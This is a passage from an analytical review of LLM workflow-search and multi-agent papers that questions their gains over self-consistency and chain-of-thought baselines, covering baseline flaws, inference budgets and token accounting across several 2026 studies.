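Self-consistency can score far below a single chain of thought when a paper reuses another paper's baseline prompts, as in the BayesFlow experiments. Yuan, Zhou and colleagues took their baseline prompts from the Meta Agent Search repository and sampled three answers for self-consistency. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam, a single chain of thought scored 77.4% and self-consistency scored 24.3%. On DROP, self-consistency lowered the score from 81.5 to 49.9.

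Voting alone cannot cause a 53-point drop in accuracy. If each sample is independently right with probability p, a vote over three is right with probability at least $3p^2 - 2p^3$. The loss is therefore at most $p - 3p^2 + 2p^3$, which peaks at 0.096 when p = 0.21. So three votes can lower expected accuracy by at most 9.6 points on any mixture of questions. The drop must come from another step, such as reading the answers or combining them.

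This fault inflates BayesFlow's average lead over self-consistency to 30.3 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The lead is 12.8 points over a single chain of thought, and 10.3 points over the best of the direct call, chain-of-thought and self-consistency on each benchmark. Most of that 10.3-point lead comes from MATH and HotpotQA.

Those two baselines also look weak. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 43.2% on MATH with chain-of-thought, below the 48.8% that AFlow reports for GPT-4o-mini on the same problems. On HotpotQA, the single chain of thought scored 45.1 with a standard deviation of 17.9, which suggests that some runs failed for technical reasons. Meta Agent Search has models reply in JSON, which seems to have hurt GPT-3.5 in the original experiments and could be responsible here too.

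The largest gain in BayesFlow's abstract, up to 65 points over "zero-shot prompting", comes from GSM8K, where Qwen2.5-7B scored 24.7% with a direct call and 90.6% with BayesFlow. A single chain of thought also scored 90.6%, so the same gain was possible without workflow search.

The experiments are otherwise unusually careful. Yuan, Zhou and colleagues repeated every experiment with three random seeds, tested each selected workflow five times and reported standard deviations. They gave the workflows no code interpreter on the six main benchmarks, so BayesFlow's lead on MATH, where it scored 69.4%, must come from prompts, answer format, extra calls or the way calls are arranged.

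They also counted the tokens used in search. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the optimizer model and Qwen2.5-7B as the executor model, AFlow used 48.6 million tokens on MMLU-Pro and found a workflow that scored 43.2%. BayesFlow used 11.9 million and reached 57.1%. In the paper's main results, a single chain of thought from the same executor model scored 53.9%, about 11 points higher than AFlow's workflow, without any search.

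BayesFlow is also the only system in the survey table with full baselines for both a weak and a strong executor model. Its overall lead over the best simple method for each benchmark falls from 20.8 points with Qwen2.5-7B to 10.3 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But much of the larger lead with Qwen comes from DROP and HotpotQA, where the baselines scored about 30. On the two multiple-choice exams, the lead grew slightly with the stronger model, from 2.3 to 4.4 points on MMLU-Pro and from 1.3 to 3.4 on GPQA. The clearer pattern is that leads are large where baselines are suspiciously weak, so these results don't establish that search matters less for stronger models.

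### The closest comparisons

Of the later papers, FlowBank comes closest to comparing methods at an equal inference budget. Yuan, Deng and colleagues list costs for every baseline. On average, weighted by the number of test questions in each benchmark, self-consistency costs $1.51 per thousand questions and FlowBank costs $1.65. FlowBank costs less and scores higher on both mathematics benchmarks. On MATH, it costs $1.78 per thousand questions, compared with $3.38 for self-consistency with five votes, and leads by 11.5 points. On AMC, another set of competition problems, it leads by 14.1 points.

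A larger budget therefore can't explain FlowBank's leads in mathematics, but tools might. Two of the AMC workflows printed in the paper finish by running Python code, which the baselines cannot do. A third, which has no code step, answers the question with three differently worded prompts and then makes one call to pick the most consistent solution. This is self-consistency with three prompts instead of one, which anyone could try without a tree search.

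The same experiments include Complex CoT, a prompt that tells the model to identify the variables, make a plan, carry it out and check the result. On one benchmark, MMLU-Pro, it scored 64.0%, compared with 51.4% for "let's think step by step" and 50.9% for five votes with the step-by-step prompt. FlowBank leads Complex CoT by 3.4 points on that benchmark, compared with 16.5 points over the five votes.

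The standard prompt probably did so badly because the model wrote hardly any reasoning, which would make the five votes mostly votes over direct answers. One chain-of-thought answer on MMLU-Pro cost about $0.00004, which buys fewer than 80 output tokens at OpenAI's price of 60 cents per million, even if the input were free.

Complex CoT scored below the standard prompt on the other four benchmarks, so a tuned baseline would have to choose its prompt separately for each one. If the baseline is the best result on each benchmark among the direct call, the two chain-of-thought prompts and the vote, FlowBank's average lead falls from 11.5 to 8.8 points. Choosing by test score slightly favours the baseline, but the paper includes no vote over Complex CoT answers, which might have done better still.

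Yuan, Deng and colleagues also tested whether the gains depend on a stronger optimizer model. They ran AFlow with either GPT-4o or Qwen3-8B, a small open model, as the optimizer and kept GPT-4o-mini as the executor. AFlow beat self-consistency by 8.5 points with GPT-4o and by 6.4 with Qwen3-8B. A stronger optimizer helps, but most of the gain remains without it. HierFlow's main experiments also support this, since they use GPT-4o-mini for every role.

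HierFlow's inference budget is much further from that of its baseline, self-consistency with five votes. It spends $0.020 and about 61,000 tokens on an average MATH question. At FlowBank's measured cost of $0.00053 for one chain of thought, the same money would pay for 37 votes. With only the search over graphs of subtasks, HierFlow costs $0.006 per question and scores 48.8%, slightly below the baseline's 49.2%. The full system's lead of 4.5 points therefore depends on the expensive inner search, and a baseline with 37 varied answers might close some of the gap.

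MaAS workflows cost only $0.00086 per MATH question, so at the same price per chain, a self-consistency baseline with a matched budget would have only one answer. Extra calls therefore don't explain why MaAS beats self-consistency with five votes. The MaAS paper reports a search cost of $3.38, compared with $22.50 for AFlow, but gives no cost for self-consistency. In FlowBank's rerun, MaAS costs almost three times as much per question and scores below AFlow on average, so its advantage may depend on the set-up.

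### Workflows that call real tools

Self-consistency is a less natural baseline for tasks that require a sequence of actions. *FLOWSCOUT* (Hao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) searches for workflows that call online services to answer questions about finance, sports, travel and weather. It finds common orders of tool calls in logs of solved tasks, turns them into a first workflow and improves it by tree search. GPT-4o-mini runs the final workflow.

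The main baselines were AFlow and a ReAct agent, which chooses each tool call as it goes. A language model graded the final answers from 0 to 1.

| Method | Correct tool calls | Answer score |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 0.39 | 0.63 |
| AFlow | no tool calls | 0.62 |
| FlowScout | 0.75 | 0.74 |

AFlow's workflows could read the tools' documentation but could not call the tools, so its results reflect tool access as much as the search method. AFlow still scored almost as well as ReAct. A model can't know tomorrow's weather without live data, so it is doubtful that the grader reliably separated real answers from plausible inventions. The score for correct tool calls is stricter because each call must match the reference log in both tool and arguments.

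Hao and colleagues chose workflows on one set of questions and tested them on another. They also repeated a sample of the tests ten times and found that FlowScout's answer scores varied 62% less than ReAct's. But FlowScout learned from logs of hundreds of solved tasks that were not given to the ReAct agent, and its workflows cost at least 24% more to run. A more closely matched baseline would include a few of those logs in the ReAct prompt and put the cost difference toward a second attempt.

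## Independent tests of searched workflows under one protocol

Most results so far come from researchers testing their own systems. In June 2026, two groups published tests of other people's systems under shared conditions. Jwalapuram and colleagues found that searched workflows rarely beat self-consistency with five votes and often cost much more. *Do More Agents Help?*, by Fu, Fang and colleagues, compared six multi-agent systems with a single agent that had the same tools. Five of the six had lower average scores than the single agent.

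### Six systems against five votes

Jwalapuram and colleagues tested Meta Agent Search (which they call ADAS, after the title of its paper), AFlow, MaAS and three other systems:

- DyLAN has one general assistant and three experts discuss each question for up to three rounds. GPT-5 wrote the expert roles.
- MAS-Zero designs workflows separately for each question. It first tries chain-of-thought, self-consistency, debate and Reflexion, in which a model criticises its own answer and tries again. Five rounds of new designs follow, and a verifier model picks one of the nine answers.
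- MAS-Orchestra uses a trained model to assign each question to agents that run the same four basic methods.

The executor models were GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open model GPT-OSS-120B. The benchmarks were GPQA-Diamond, SWE-Bench Lite, HLE-Maths (the mathematics part of the very difficult Humanity's Last Exam), BrowseComp-Plus (research questions that draw on a fixed collection of over 100,000 documents) and a finance task that the group built for the study.

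The table gives accuracy with GPT-5 and, in brackets, the total cost in dollars, which includes any search.

| Benchmark | Test questions | CoT | CoT-SC, N = 5 | Meta Agent Search | AFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 166 | 87.14% (7) | 87.35% (46) | 85.23% (832) | 84.13% (275) |
| HLE-Maths | 168 | 29.87% (34) | 33.92% (116) | 34.60% (847) | 32.73% (785) |
| SWE-Bench Lite | 168 | 43.91% (15) | 57.09% (286) | 27.23% (125) | 39.05% (998) |
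| BrowseComp-Plus | 268 | 83.33% (13) | 83.92% (67) | 67.63% (650) | 75.79% (190) |
| Finance task | 588 | 48.53% (147) | 56.97% (478) | 20.24% (427) | 56.86% (901) |

Self-consistency matched or beat AFlow on all five benchmarks and beat Meta Agent Search on four, but several of the gaps are too small to mean much. On GPQA-Diamond, it led Meta Agent Search by three or four questions and AFlow by about five, and it tied with AFlow on the finance task. The large gaps were on SWE-Bench Lite and BrowseComp-Plus, where both searched workflows also scored below a single chain of thought.

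The pattern was similar with GPT-4o. AFlow trailed self-consistency by 2.0 to 2.6 points on GPQA-Diamond, HLE-Maths and the finance task, by 7.3 on BrowseComp-Plus and by 11.4 on SWE-Bench Lite.

### Where other systems beat the vote

Jwalapuram and colleagues write in their abstract that automatically designed systems consistently underperform self-consistency, but their results include several exceptions. Most of these come from systems other than AFlow and Meta Agent Search.

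The clearest exceptions are on HLE-Maths with GPT-5, where five of the six systems scored higher than self-consistency. MAS-Zero scored 38.2%, compared with 33.9% for self-consistency, a lead of about seven problems, but it cost 11 times as much. The same money would pay for 38 chains of thought per problem. Moving from one answer to a vote over five added 4 points, so a larger vote might have closed the gap.

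MAS-Orchestra's result is harder to explain by budget. It scored 37.6% and cost $147, only 27% more than self-consistency. DyLAN scored 35.5% and cost about the same as self-consistency. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, DyLAN led by 6 points, although that figure comes from a single run.

Jwalapuram and colleagues suggest that a model must already be strong before elaborate coordination helps it. The formula for debate in the section on voting suggests that the number of answers the initial vote had right also matters, because extra calls can spoil them. If later calls spoil 5% of the right answers, the loss is about 1.7 points on HLE-Maths, where few initial answers are right, and 4.4 on GPQA-Diamond. The two explanations are compatible. GPT-4o had even fewer right answers to lose on HLE-Maths, under 5%, but gained nothing from any system, which is consistent with it being too weak to benefit.

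Tools may have helped MaAS, one of the winners. It could run Python code on HLE-Maths and scored 35.3%, while AFlow had no code operator there and scored 32.7%.

Other exceptions are on GPQA-Diamond, where DyLAN beat self-consistency with two models. It scored 75.7% against 71.5% with GPT-OSS-120B, at less than half the cost, and 87.3% against 83.1% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, also at lower cost. Each lead is about seven questions. With GPT-5, DyLAN trailed by 5 points, so a user could not have known in advance which method to choose.

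### A finance task that rewards structure

Isolated benchmark questions may offer little work to divide among agents, so Jwalapuram and colleagues built Synthetic Multi-Hop Financial Reasoning, a task that splits naturally into parts. Each problem lists about a month of real stock prices and the trades of two to six investors. Every investor has completed several trades and has also sold shares of one other stock that they have yet to buy. One example question is which investor could have met a profit target for the whole portfolio earliest by buying those shares.

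Suppose an investor's completed trades cost C and made a profit P, and the investor then sold n shares at price s. To reach a target return r, the investor can pay at most

$$b_{\max} = \frac{P + ns - rC}{n(1+r)}$$

per share. In a printed example, George made $957 on trades that cost about $52,627 and sold 64 Nvidia shares at $184.84. With a 1% target, George can pay up to $189.67, and the first day with a low enough price is 29 December 2025. Michael's first such day is 20 January 2026 and Kevin has none, so the answer is George.

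The group also designed a workflow for this task by hand. One model call extracts the investors' names, the target and the type of question. For each investor, a second call extracts the trades and prices, a third calculates the highest acceptable price, and a fourth looks up the matching dates. Ordinary Python code coordinates these calls, processes the investors in parallel and then compares their dates.

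| Executor model | CoT-SC, N = 5 | AFlow | Hand-designed workflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.1% ($170) | 19.8% ($293) | 22.6% ($245) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.1% ($15) | 20.3% ($18) | 36.1% ($5) |
| GPT-5 | 57.0% ($478) | 56.9% ($901) | 96.5% ($555) |

With GPT-5, the hand-designed workflow raised accuracy by 39.5 points and cost 16% more than self-consistency. With GPT-OSS-120B, it gained 10 points at about a third of the cost. Only GPT-4o did not benefit, which the group attributes to persistent errors in calculation and retrieval. On a suitable task, a workflow can therefore be far better than voting, even when a search does not find it. AFlow's search could have produced similar extraction and calculation prompts, but the workflow it found with GPT-5 was no better than voting.

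The automatic systems also had some success. DyLAN beat self-consistency by 6.6 points with GPT-OSS-120B at 5 times the cost, and by 4.3 points with GPT-5 at 2.5 times the cost. MAS-Orchestra gained 6.0 points with GPT-5 at 1.9 times the cost. Jwalapuram and colleagues report that all three gains are statistically significant.

The same people wrote the hand-designed workflow and the problems, and it follows the steps that the problem generator uses to compute the answer. This gives the workflow an advantage besides its division into calls. A fair test of the structure would put the same steps into one chain-of-thought prompt and then take a vote.

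Such a prompt might help a lot, because the question is ambiguous. A 1% "overall portfolio profit" could be measured against the cost of the completed trades alone, or against that cost plus the new purchase. The first reading gives George a price limit of $191.57 and the second gives $189.67, a difference that would change the winning date in some problems. The printed solution uses the first reading for the dollar target but the second for the price limit. If the calculator's prompt specifies the intended rule, some of the 39.5 points come from that instruction rather than from using several calls.

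Long inputs are a less likely reason for self-consistency's low score. The group calls the task context-heavy and in one place mentions more than 50,000 tokens, but the average problem in its statistics is only 4,281 tokens long.

### Conditions that held the searches back

Jwalapuram and colleagues made several choices that probably lowered the scores of AFlow and Meta Agent Search.

AFlow received only three operators on every benchmark: a call with a free prompt, a chain-of-thought call and a call that picks the most consistent answer. It lacked the code interpreter and the test runner behind its two largest leads in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. Removing these tools hurts AFlow but makes the comparison fairer to self-consistency, which had no such tools either. The result suggests that AFlow loses its advantage when the methods have the same tools, at least on these tasks. The study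 does not directly check the original numbers, because it uses none of AFlow's six original benchmarks.

Meta Agent Search ran for fewer rounds than its default of 30 in most of the GPT-5 experiments: 15 on HLE-Maths, 10 on BrowseComp-Plus and the finance task, and 5 on SWE-Bench Lite. The shorter searches must have limited what it could find, but they can't fully explain the finance result, which was 28 points below chain-of-thought even though chain-of-thought was already in the starting archive. The reply format is a possible cause, as it was in Zhang and colleagues' rerun.

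Most searches chose a workflow by its score on only 32 validation questions, and the finance searches used 16. An accuracy of 50% has a standard error of 8.8 points on 32 questions and 12.5 points on 16. In the earlier example of 30 workflows whose true accuracies vary by 3 points, choosing the workflow that scores best on 128 questions produces a true gain of 3.6 points. The gain falls to 2.1 points with 32 questions and 1.5 points with 16.

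The group also used one model as both optimizer and executor, which is sensible when testing the search. But in practice, developers can have a strong model design a workflow once, then run it with a cheap model.

Each system kept its default temperature, and AFlow's default is 0 for most models. About half of AFlow's final workflows only repeated one prompt three times and combined the answers, as a later section describes. If GPT-4o ran at temperature 0, those three answers would have been nearly identical.

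With Gemini 2.5 Pro, AFlow scored 0.00% on SWE-Bench Lite at a cost of $434. A single chain of thought solved 28.7% of the tasks, so AFlow's score is almost certainly due to a technical failure and can't be used to judge the workflow's reasoning. AFlow could have produced code patches in the wrong format, the same problem that led the group to exclude GPT-OSS-120B from this benchmark. *ST-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for automatically generated multi-agent systems on scientific data, measures the quality of answers separately from the share of queries answered. Similar metrics would show whether a workflow reasoned badly or failed to produce usable output.

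### How the baseline and the bill affect the gap

Reporting the best test score from several implementations of each baseline also favours self-consistency. If there were six equally good versions and each score averaged three runs, the reported variation between runs on GPQA-Diamond implies that the best score would be about 0.8 points too high with GPT-5 and 2.7 with GPT-4o. The GPT-4o error is slightly larger than AFlow's entire deficit with that model.

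Differences between the two published versions of the results can matter much more than random variation. On the finance task with GPT-5, self-consistency scores 49.1% on the project page for Jwalapuram and colleagues' study but 57.0% in the paper. The hand-designed workflow scores almost the same in both, at 96.7% and 96.5%. AFlow's 56.9% would lead self-consistency by nearly 8 points using the project page's score, but the two are tied using the paper's. With GPT-OSS-120B, AFlow's 20.3% is below both self-consistency scores, 22.4% and 26.1%.

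Using the best version is reasonable, since a tuned baseline should not suffer from a poor implementation, but the group should have chosen that version on validation questions. Applying the same rule to the searched systems would let each of them use the best available prompt format and answer extraction.

Other choices instead put self-consistency at a disadvantage. It always had five votes, even against systems that used far more compute per question, and nobody tuned its prompt. An equal compute budget and a tuned prompt could have strengthened the baseline further.

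The reported cost of up to ten times as much needs a separate correction, because it spreads the cost of a one-off search over only a few hundred test questions. On GPQA-Diamond, a full AFlow search generates about 3,200 validation answers, while the test has only 166 questions. The search probably accounted for most of AFlow's $275 cost, and its cost per question would fall if people used the workflow to answer more questions. This correction does not apply to MAS-Zero, which repeats its search for every question.

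Cost accounting also differs between systems. MAS-Orchestra used a model its developers had already trained, so its cost excludes that training. On GPQA-Diamond with GPT-5, DyLAN, MaAS and MAS-Orchestra all cost less than self-consistency, but none scored higher.

BrowseComp-Plus may have tested reading rather than searching in this comparison. AFlow scored 76% with GPT-5 even though none of its three operators can search a document collection, so the documents were probably part of the prompt. Jwalapuram and colleagues acknowledge that they worked mainly in closed or semi-closed contexts and did not test a wide range of tools. They also tested no Claude or Llama models and did not adjust the searches' settings.

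These objections weaken the claim that searched workflows are worse than self-consistency, because the set-up could have caused some of the deficits, but they give much less support to the claim that searched workflows are better. More validation questions might help AFlow choose a better workflow, but in this study it did not clearly beat self-consistency with any of the four models.

### One agent or several, with the same tools

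Fu and colleagues built BenchAgent, a framework that gives every system the same questions, model, tools and scoring program. Their baseline is a single agent that can take up to 15 steps and call a search helper. Nine of the ten benchmarks allowed only a Python interpreter, while HotpotQA allowed a full set of tools. Since the baseline can run code, the comparison avoids one of the main problems in the AFlow paper. But the comparison does not include AFlow, Meta Agent Search or self-consistency.

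In the June version of the paper, each system used GPT-4.1 to answer each of 3,302 questions once. The average below weights the ten benchmarks equally, and the last two columns compare each system with the single agent. BBH is a set of hard reasoning tasks, and IFEval tests whether a reply follows explicit instructions.

| System | How it works | Average | Largest gain | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
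| Single agent | One agent with tools | 74.1% | – | – |
| EvoAgent | Varies the agent's prompt for each question | 75.6% | 15.8 (BBH) | 10.0 (AIME) |
| LLM-Debate | Two agents debate, a third call combines | 71.6% | 9.2 (HumanEval) | 20.0 (AIME) |
| ChatEval | Three experts discuss for two rounds | 68.8% | 21.5 (IFEval) | 43.3 (AIME) |
| Jarvis | A controller divides the work into tasks | 66.9% | 7.6 (MBPP) | 24.8 (BBH) |
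| CAMEL | One agent instructs another | 66.4% | 6.8 (MBPP) | 26.4 (MMLU-Pro) |
| AutoGen | An agent answers and a critic reviews | 62.8% | 4.7 (MBPP) | 26.7 (AIME) |

Every system gained on at least one benchmark, so using multiple agents can help with particular tasks. Fu and colleagues suggest that debate helps when proposed answers are easy to check, as with programs. Token use did not predict the scores. ChatEval used almost four times as many tokens as the single agent and scored 5 points lower on average.

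EvoAgent was the only system with a higher average than the single agent. In a revised version from October, the group ran every system three times and pooled the questions, which gave EvoAgent 79.70% and the single agent 76.65%. The lead grew from 1.4 points to 3.1 because of the change in averaging. Pooling the June results also gives a lead of about 3.0 points, because AIME's 30 problems then count for less than 1% of the total instead of 10%. Nearly two thirds of that pooled lead comes from BBH.

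EvoAgent is an automatic search, but it works differently from AFlow. For each question, it proceeds as follows:

1. Three agents with different prompts answer the question.
2. A model combines pairs of their prompts into five new ones, and agents with these prompts answer too.
3. A model varies the prompts again to create eight more agents.
4. The program ranks the last nine candidates by how well their answers agree with the others and keeps five.
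5. A final model call combines those five answers.

This closely resembles self-consistency with varied prompts. The search has no validation questions or correct answers to guide it, so it uses agreement between answers as the score. The single agent answers only once. The most important missing baseline is a vote over several of its answers, which might have produced the same gain.

EvoAgent's recorded usage is about 34,000 tokens per question, compared with 27,000 for the single agent. That is surprisingly low for a system with up to 16 candidate agents. Fu and colleagues do not fill in missing usage records, so the true usage may be higher.

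### What went wrong in the multi-agent systems

In a case study of ChatEval on GSM8K, Fu and colleagues compared the first expert's answer with the final output on 371 problems from one run. The first answer was right on 350. Discussion corrected 6 of the 21 wrong answers, but 36 of the right ones ended up wrong, so accuracy fell from 94.3% to 86.3%.

Some of ChatEval's errors may arise after the experts' discussion. One problem asks how many pieces of fruit remain from 3 apples, 5 bananas and 6 oranges after someone eats 2. The first expert correctly answered 12 and later replies agreed, including the last one recorded, but the final output was 10. A better final step might therefore recover some of ChatEval's deficit without any change to the discussion.

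The systems in BenchAgent are also reconstructions. In a separate check, the group compared independent versions of four systems with official results on six datasets. EvoAgent's scores differed by 6.8 points on average and by up to 12.7. Reconstruction doesn't account for all of this, because the base models sometimes differed too, but the differences are larger than EvoAgent's lead over the single agent.

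### A workflow generated at run time

Fu and colleagues also tested a system that creates its agents while it works. They ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with GPT-4.1 on GAIA, a set of 165 questions at three levels of difficulty that often require web searches and file reading. A lead agent set up a planner, a solver, a verifier and a writer, which exchanged messages and files. The overall score for GLM-5, a different model, is the average of its scores on the three levels, weighted by the number of questions in each.

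| System | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent, GPT-4.1 | 58.8% | 30.0% | 19.2% | 37.6% |
| Jarvis, GPT-4.1 | 66.0% | 43.0% | 19.2% | 46.7% |
| Claude Code workflow, GPT-4.1 | 60.8% | 69.6% | 69.2% | 66.7% |
| Single agent, GLM-5 | 81.1% | 64.0% | 38.5% | 65.5% |

The Claude Code workflow led Jarvis, the best of the other GPT-4.1 systems, by 20 points and used less than a sixth as many recorded tokens. The conditions were unequal, so this is not strong evidence for workflows generated at run time. Claude Code used its own tools and context management. The other systems had fixed step limits, while most of Claude Code's limits are unknown. In the October version, Fu and colleagues present the result as a separate case study and state that the resource budgets do not match. They propose follow-ups that include running the workflow without subagents and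 without the verifier, which would show whether either causes the gain.

The scores by level are another reason for doubt, because every other system did much worse on the hardest questions than on the easiest, while the Claude Code workflow did slightly better on the hardest. One printed trace is for a question about the number of nonindigenous crocodiles found in Florida between 2000 and 2020, according to a government database. The solver gave the correct answer, 11, and cited the database, but the trace records no lookup. The verifier checked the format and whether the reasoning was consistent, then passed the answer on.

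GPT-4.1 may have remembered the answer, since GAIA is a public benchmark. The answer could also have leaked through the task files from which the planner read the questions, if those files contained it. The surviving logs record only three web searches, but they cover only some of the runs, so other searches may be missing. Until someone reruns the test with complete logs and unpublished questions, the 20-point lead is weak evidence about workflow design.

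Changing the model had an effect of similar size. The single agent scored 28 points higher with GLM-5 than with GPT-4.1, which brought it almost level with the Claude Code workflow. When the group ran the BenchAgent systems on GAIA with Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model, all six multi-agent systems scored below the single agent.

### Why the two studies differ

The two studies disagree less than their results suggest. Jwalapuram and colleagues compared searched systems with self-consistency using five votes, while Fu and colleagues compared multi-agent systems with a single attempt by one agent. A system that generates many answers and combines them can beat a single attempt even if it can't beat a vote. EvoAgent's lead is therefore compatible with AFlow and Meta Agent Search failing to beat self-consistency.

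The tasks also differ in what can improve a system's results. When the prompt contains all the information needed, more samples or better reasoning can help. On GAIA, a system can also gain by searching better, keeping notes or recovering from a failed tool call, and voting over answers provides none of these. The Claude Code result may reflect such advantages, but a single agent with good software could have them as easily as a team.

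Two papers from October 2026 report that many earlier multi-agent systems scored below chain-of-thought. In *MAS-Loop* (2026), five of six earlier systems had lower average scores than self-consistency, and four had lower averages than plain chain-of-thought. *MAS-Gate* (2026) reports that all six of its multi-agent baselines scored below chain-of-thought on VitaBench, though one beat it on two other benchmarks, ALFWorld and ScienceWorld. Each paper proposes a new system that outperforms everything else in its tables, so the researchers had little reason to tune the older systems. But they had no more reason to tune chain-of-thought, and it still beat most of the older systems in *MAS-Loop* and all of those tested on VitaBench in *MAS-Gate*.

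## Experiments that give both sides the same inference budget

In the independent tests, self-consistency had five votes regardless of how much compute its rival used. Other researchers have matched the inference budgets, mostly for hand-designed workflows, and their results conflict. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, limited a single model and a group of agents to the same amount of reasoning, and the single model usually did as well or better. Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, matched running time instead, and two kinds of multi-agent group beat self-consistency by 1.3 and 2.7 points.

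Kapoor and colleagues had already argued in *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) that agent evaluations should control for cost. In *Reasoning in Token Economies* (2024), Wang, Jain and colleagues found that many elaborate prompting strategies did no better than simple ones with the same budget. Huang and colleagues found that debate did not outperform self-consistency on GSM8K when both used the same number of responses.

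Exactly equal budgets are hard to arrange but not always necessary. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) rules out a gain if a simple baseline does as well on the same budget or a smaller one, and credits a gain only if the baseline had at least as large a budget. AFlow's HumanEval result meets the second condition for money, since the five-vote baseline it beat cost three and a half times as much, but not for tools.

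Sajjadi Mohammadabadi applied the rule to 516 multi-agent results from nine studies. In 356 of them, a baseline with an equal or smaller inference budget did at least as well. In 51, the multi-agent system beat a baseline with an equal or larger budget, and the other 109 were undecided. Most of the nine studies were designed to question multi-agent systems, so these shares don't represent the whole literature.

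### One long chain against a group

Tran and Kiela counted thinking tokens, which are the tokens of intermediate reasoning, excluding prompts and final answers. They capped these at values between 100 and 10,000 per question. A single agent could use the whole budget on one chain of thought, while a group of agents had to divide it. The questions came from FRAMES and MuSiQue, two benchmarks that require combining several facts. The models were Qwen3-30B-A3B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all of which reason before they answer.

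The table shows four of the five group designs. In the sequential design, a planner splits the question into steps, each agent carries out one step and passes on its result, and a final call combines the results. In parallel roles, two solvers, a fact extractor and a sceptic work separately, and a final call combines their output. In debate, two agents answer and criticise each other, and a judge picks an answer. In the ensemble, several agents answer independently and a judge picks one of their answers. Scores are averages over the four models and two benchmarks.

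| Cap on thinking tokens | Single agent | Sequential | Parallel roles | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 36.3% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 36.5% | 38.0% | 31.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.1% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 39.8% | 40.3% | 37.2% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 41.7% | 42.0% | 41.1% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.3% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

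The single agent leads the best group by 3.0 points at a cap of 1,000 tokens and by 0.3 at 10,000. Splitting the budget probably explains much of the larger gap at 1,000. If debate's two answers and two critiques share 1,000 tokens evenly, each gets about 250, which may be too few to finish the reasoning. With a high cap, the split no longer matters, and most groups catch up.

The sequential design remains less accurate than the single agent, by more than chance would produce. At 1,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 124 of the 1,175 MuSiQue questions correctly as a single agent but not as a sequential group, and 72 the other way around. The difference of 52 questions is 3.7 times its standard error. For Qwen, the counts are 96 and 60, a difference of 2.9 standard errors. The paper's confidence intervals are too narrow, so its smaller differences are less certain than they appear. One of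 Qwen's intervals is 1.1 points wide, whereas 1,175 questions would normally give a width of about 5.

The sequential group tended to stray from the question. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, its reasoning covered about twice as many people, places and other entities as the single agent's. Of the 124 questions that only the sequential group got wrong, 23 had the right answer in the group's reasoning but not in its final answer. Some of the errors therefore came from the last step, and a better final prompt might fix them.

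### A cap is not the same as spending

The single agent often stopped long before it reached its cap. On FRAMES, with a cap of 10,000 thinking tokens, DeepSeek used an average of 960 as a single agent and scored 45.6%. As an ensemble, it used more than three times as many, 3,163, and scored 45.8%.

This makes the single agent look efficient, but it doesn't show what the agent could do with the rest of its budget. Raising the cap did not lengthen its reasoning much. Tran and Kiela did not test self-consistency, though sampling three complete chains and taking a vote would have used about as many tokens as their ensemble. The ensemble is only a rough substitute for self-consistency because its members share one cap and a judge, not a vote, chooses the answer.

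The groups' large lead under a 100-token cap comes partly from faulty token accounting. On FRAMES with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the sequential design scored 65.4% and the single agent 36.8%, but Google's API reported 281 thinking tokens for the group and 84 for the single agent. The API does not strictly enforce the cap, and its token counts can be far higher than the visible reasoning suggests. With a cap of 500, the single agent scored 60.0%.

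On MuSiQue with Gemini 2.5 Pro, debate scored 47.0% at a cap of 5,000 tokens, compared with 41.9% for the single agent. Tran and Kiela also tried a longer prompt that tells the single agent to list ambiguities, compare at least two interpretations and choose one before answering. This raised its score to 45.5%, closing 3.6 points of the 5.1-point gap with about half of debate's reported tokens. The longer prompt didn't help the two open models on average, so tuning the baseline would require choosing a prompt for each model.

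### What the information argument assumes

Tran and Kiela also give a theoretical reason to expect the single agent to win. Let Y be the right answer, C everything the single agent can see, including its earlier reasoning, and M the messages that a group passes along. The group computes M from C, possibly with some randomness, so M can't contain more information about the answer than C does. This is the data processing inequality:

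$$I(Y;C) \ge I(Y;M).$$

Anyone who has C could produce the messages themselves and then apply whatever rule the group uses, so the lowest possible error rate from C is no higher than the lowest possible from M.

The argument assumes that the single agent makes perfect use of its context. Without that assumption, it supports few conclusions about real models. A chain of thought is also computed from the question and adds no information about the answer, but it helps because a model can't work out everything in one step. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves a similar result for groups whose members all see the same evidence, and notes that it doesn't imply whether debate or voting is better when both use the same number of tokens.

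To test the assumption, Tran and Kiela damaged Qwen's reasoning before it answered MuSiQue questions. When they replaced 30% of the reasoning tokens with random ones, the single agent led the sequential group 24.3% to 21.7%. At 70%, the group led 22.5% to 20.0%. This reversal fits their prediction, but the group's lead amounts to only about 30 questions. The single agent stayed ahead when they instead deleted 70% of the words or added 30 irrelevant sentences.

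The argument doesn't apply to workflows that use tools, because running a program on a test produces new information, which a model can't always derive from the question. The workflows behind AFlow's largest lead, on MBPP, are therefore exempt.

An agent can also get new evidence from another agent. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi built a puzzle with four candidate answers and divided the clues among five copies of Llama 3.1 8B. Debate found the right answer 18.2% of the time, compared with 1.0% for 30 separate votes that used nearly the same number of tokens. Both did worse than random guessing (25%). Debate scored 24.8% when the agents received messages about unrelated puzzles. A single call given all the clues scored 92.5%. When all the evidence fits in one prompt, dividing it seems to create a problem that the agents then fail to solve.

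### Equal running time

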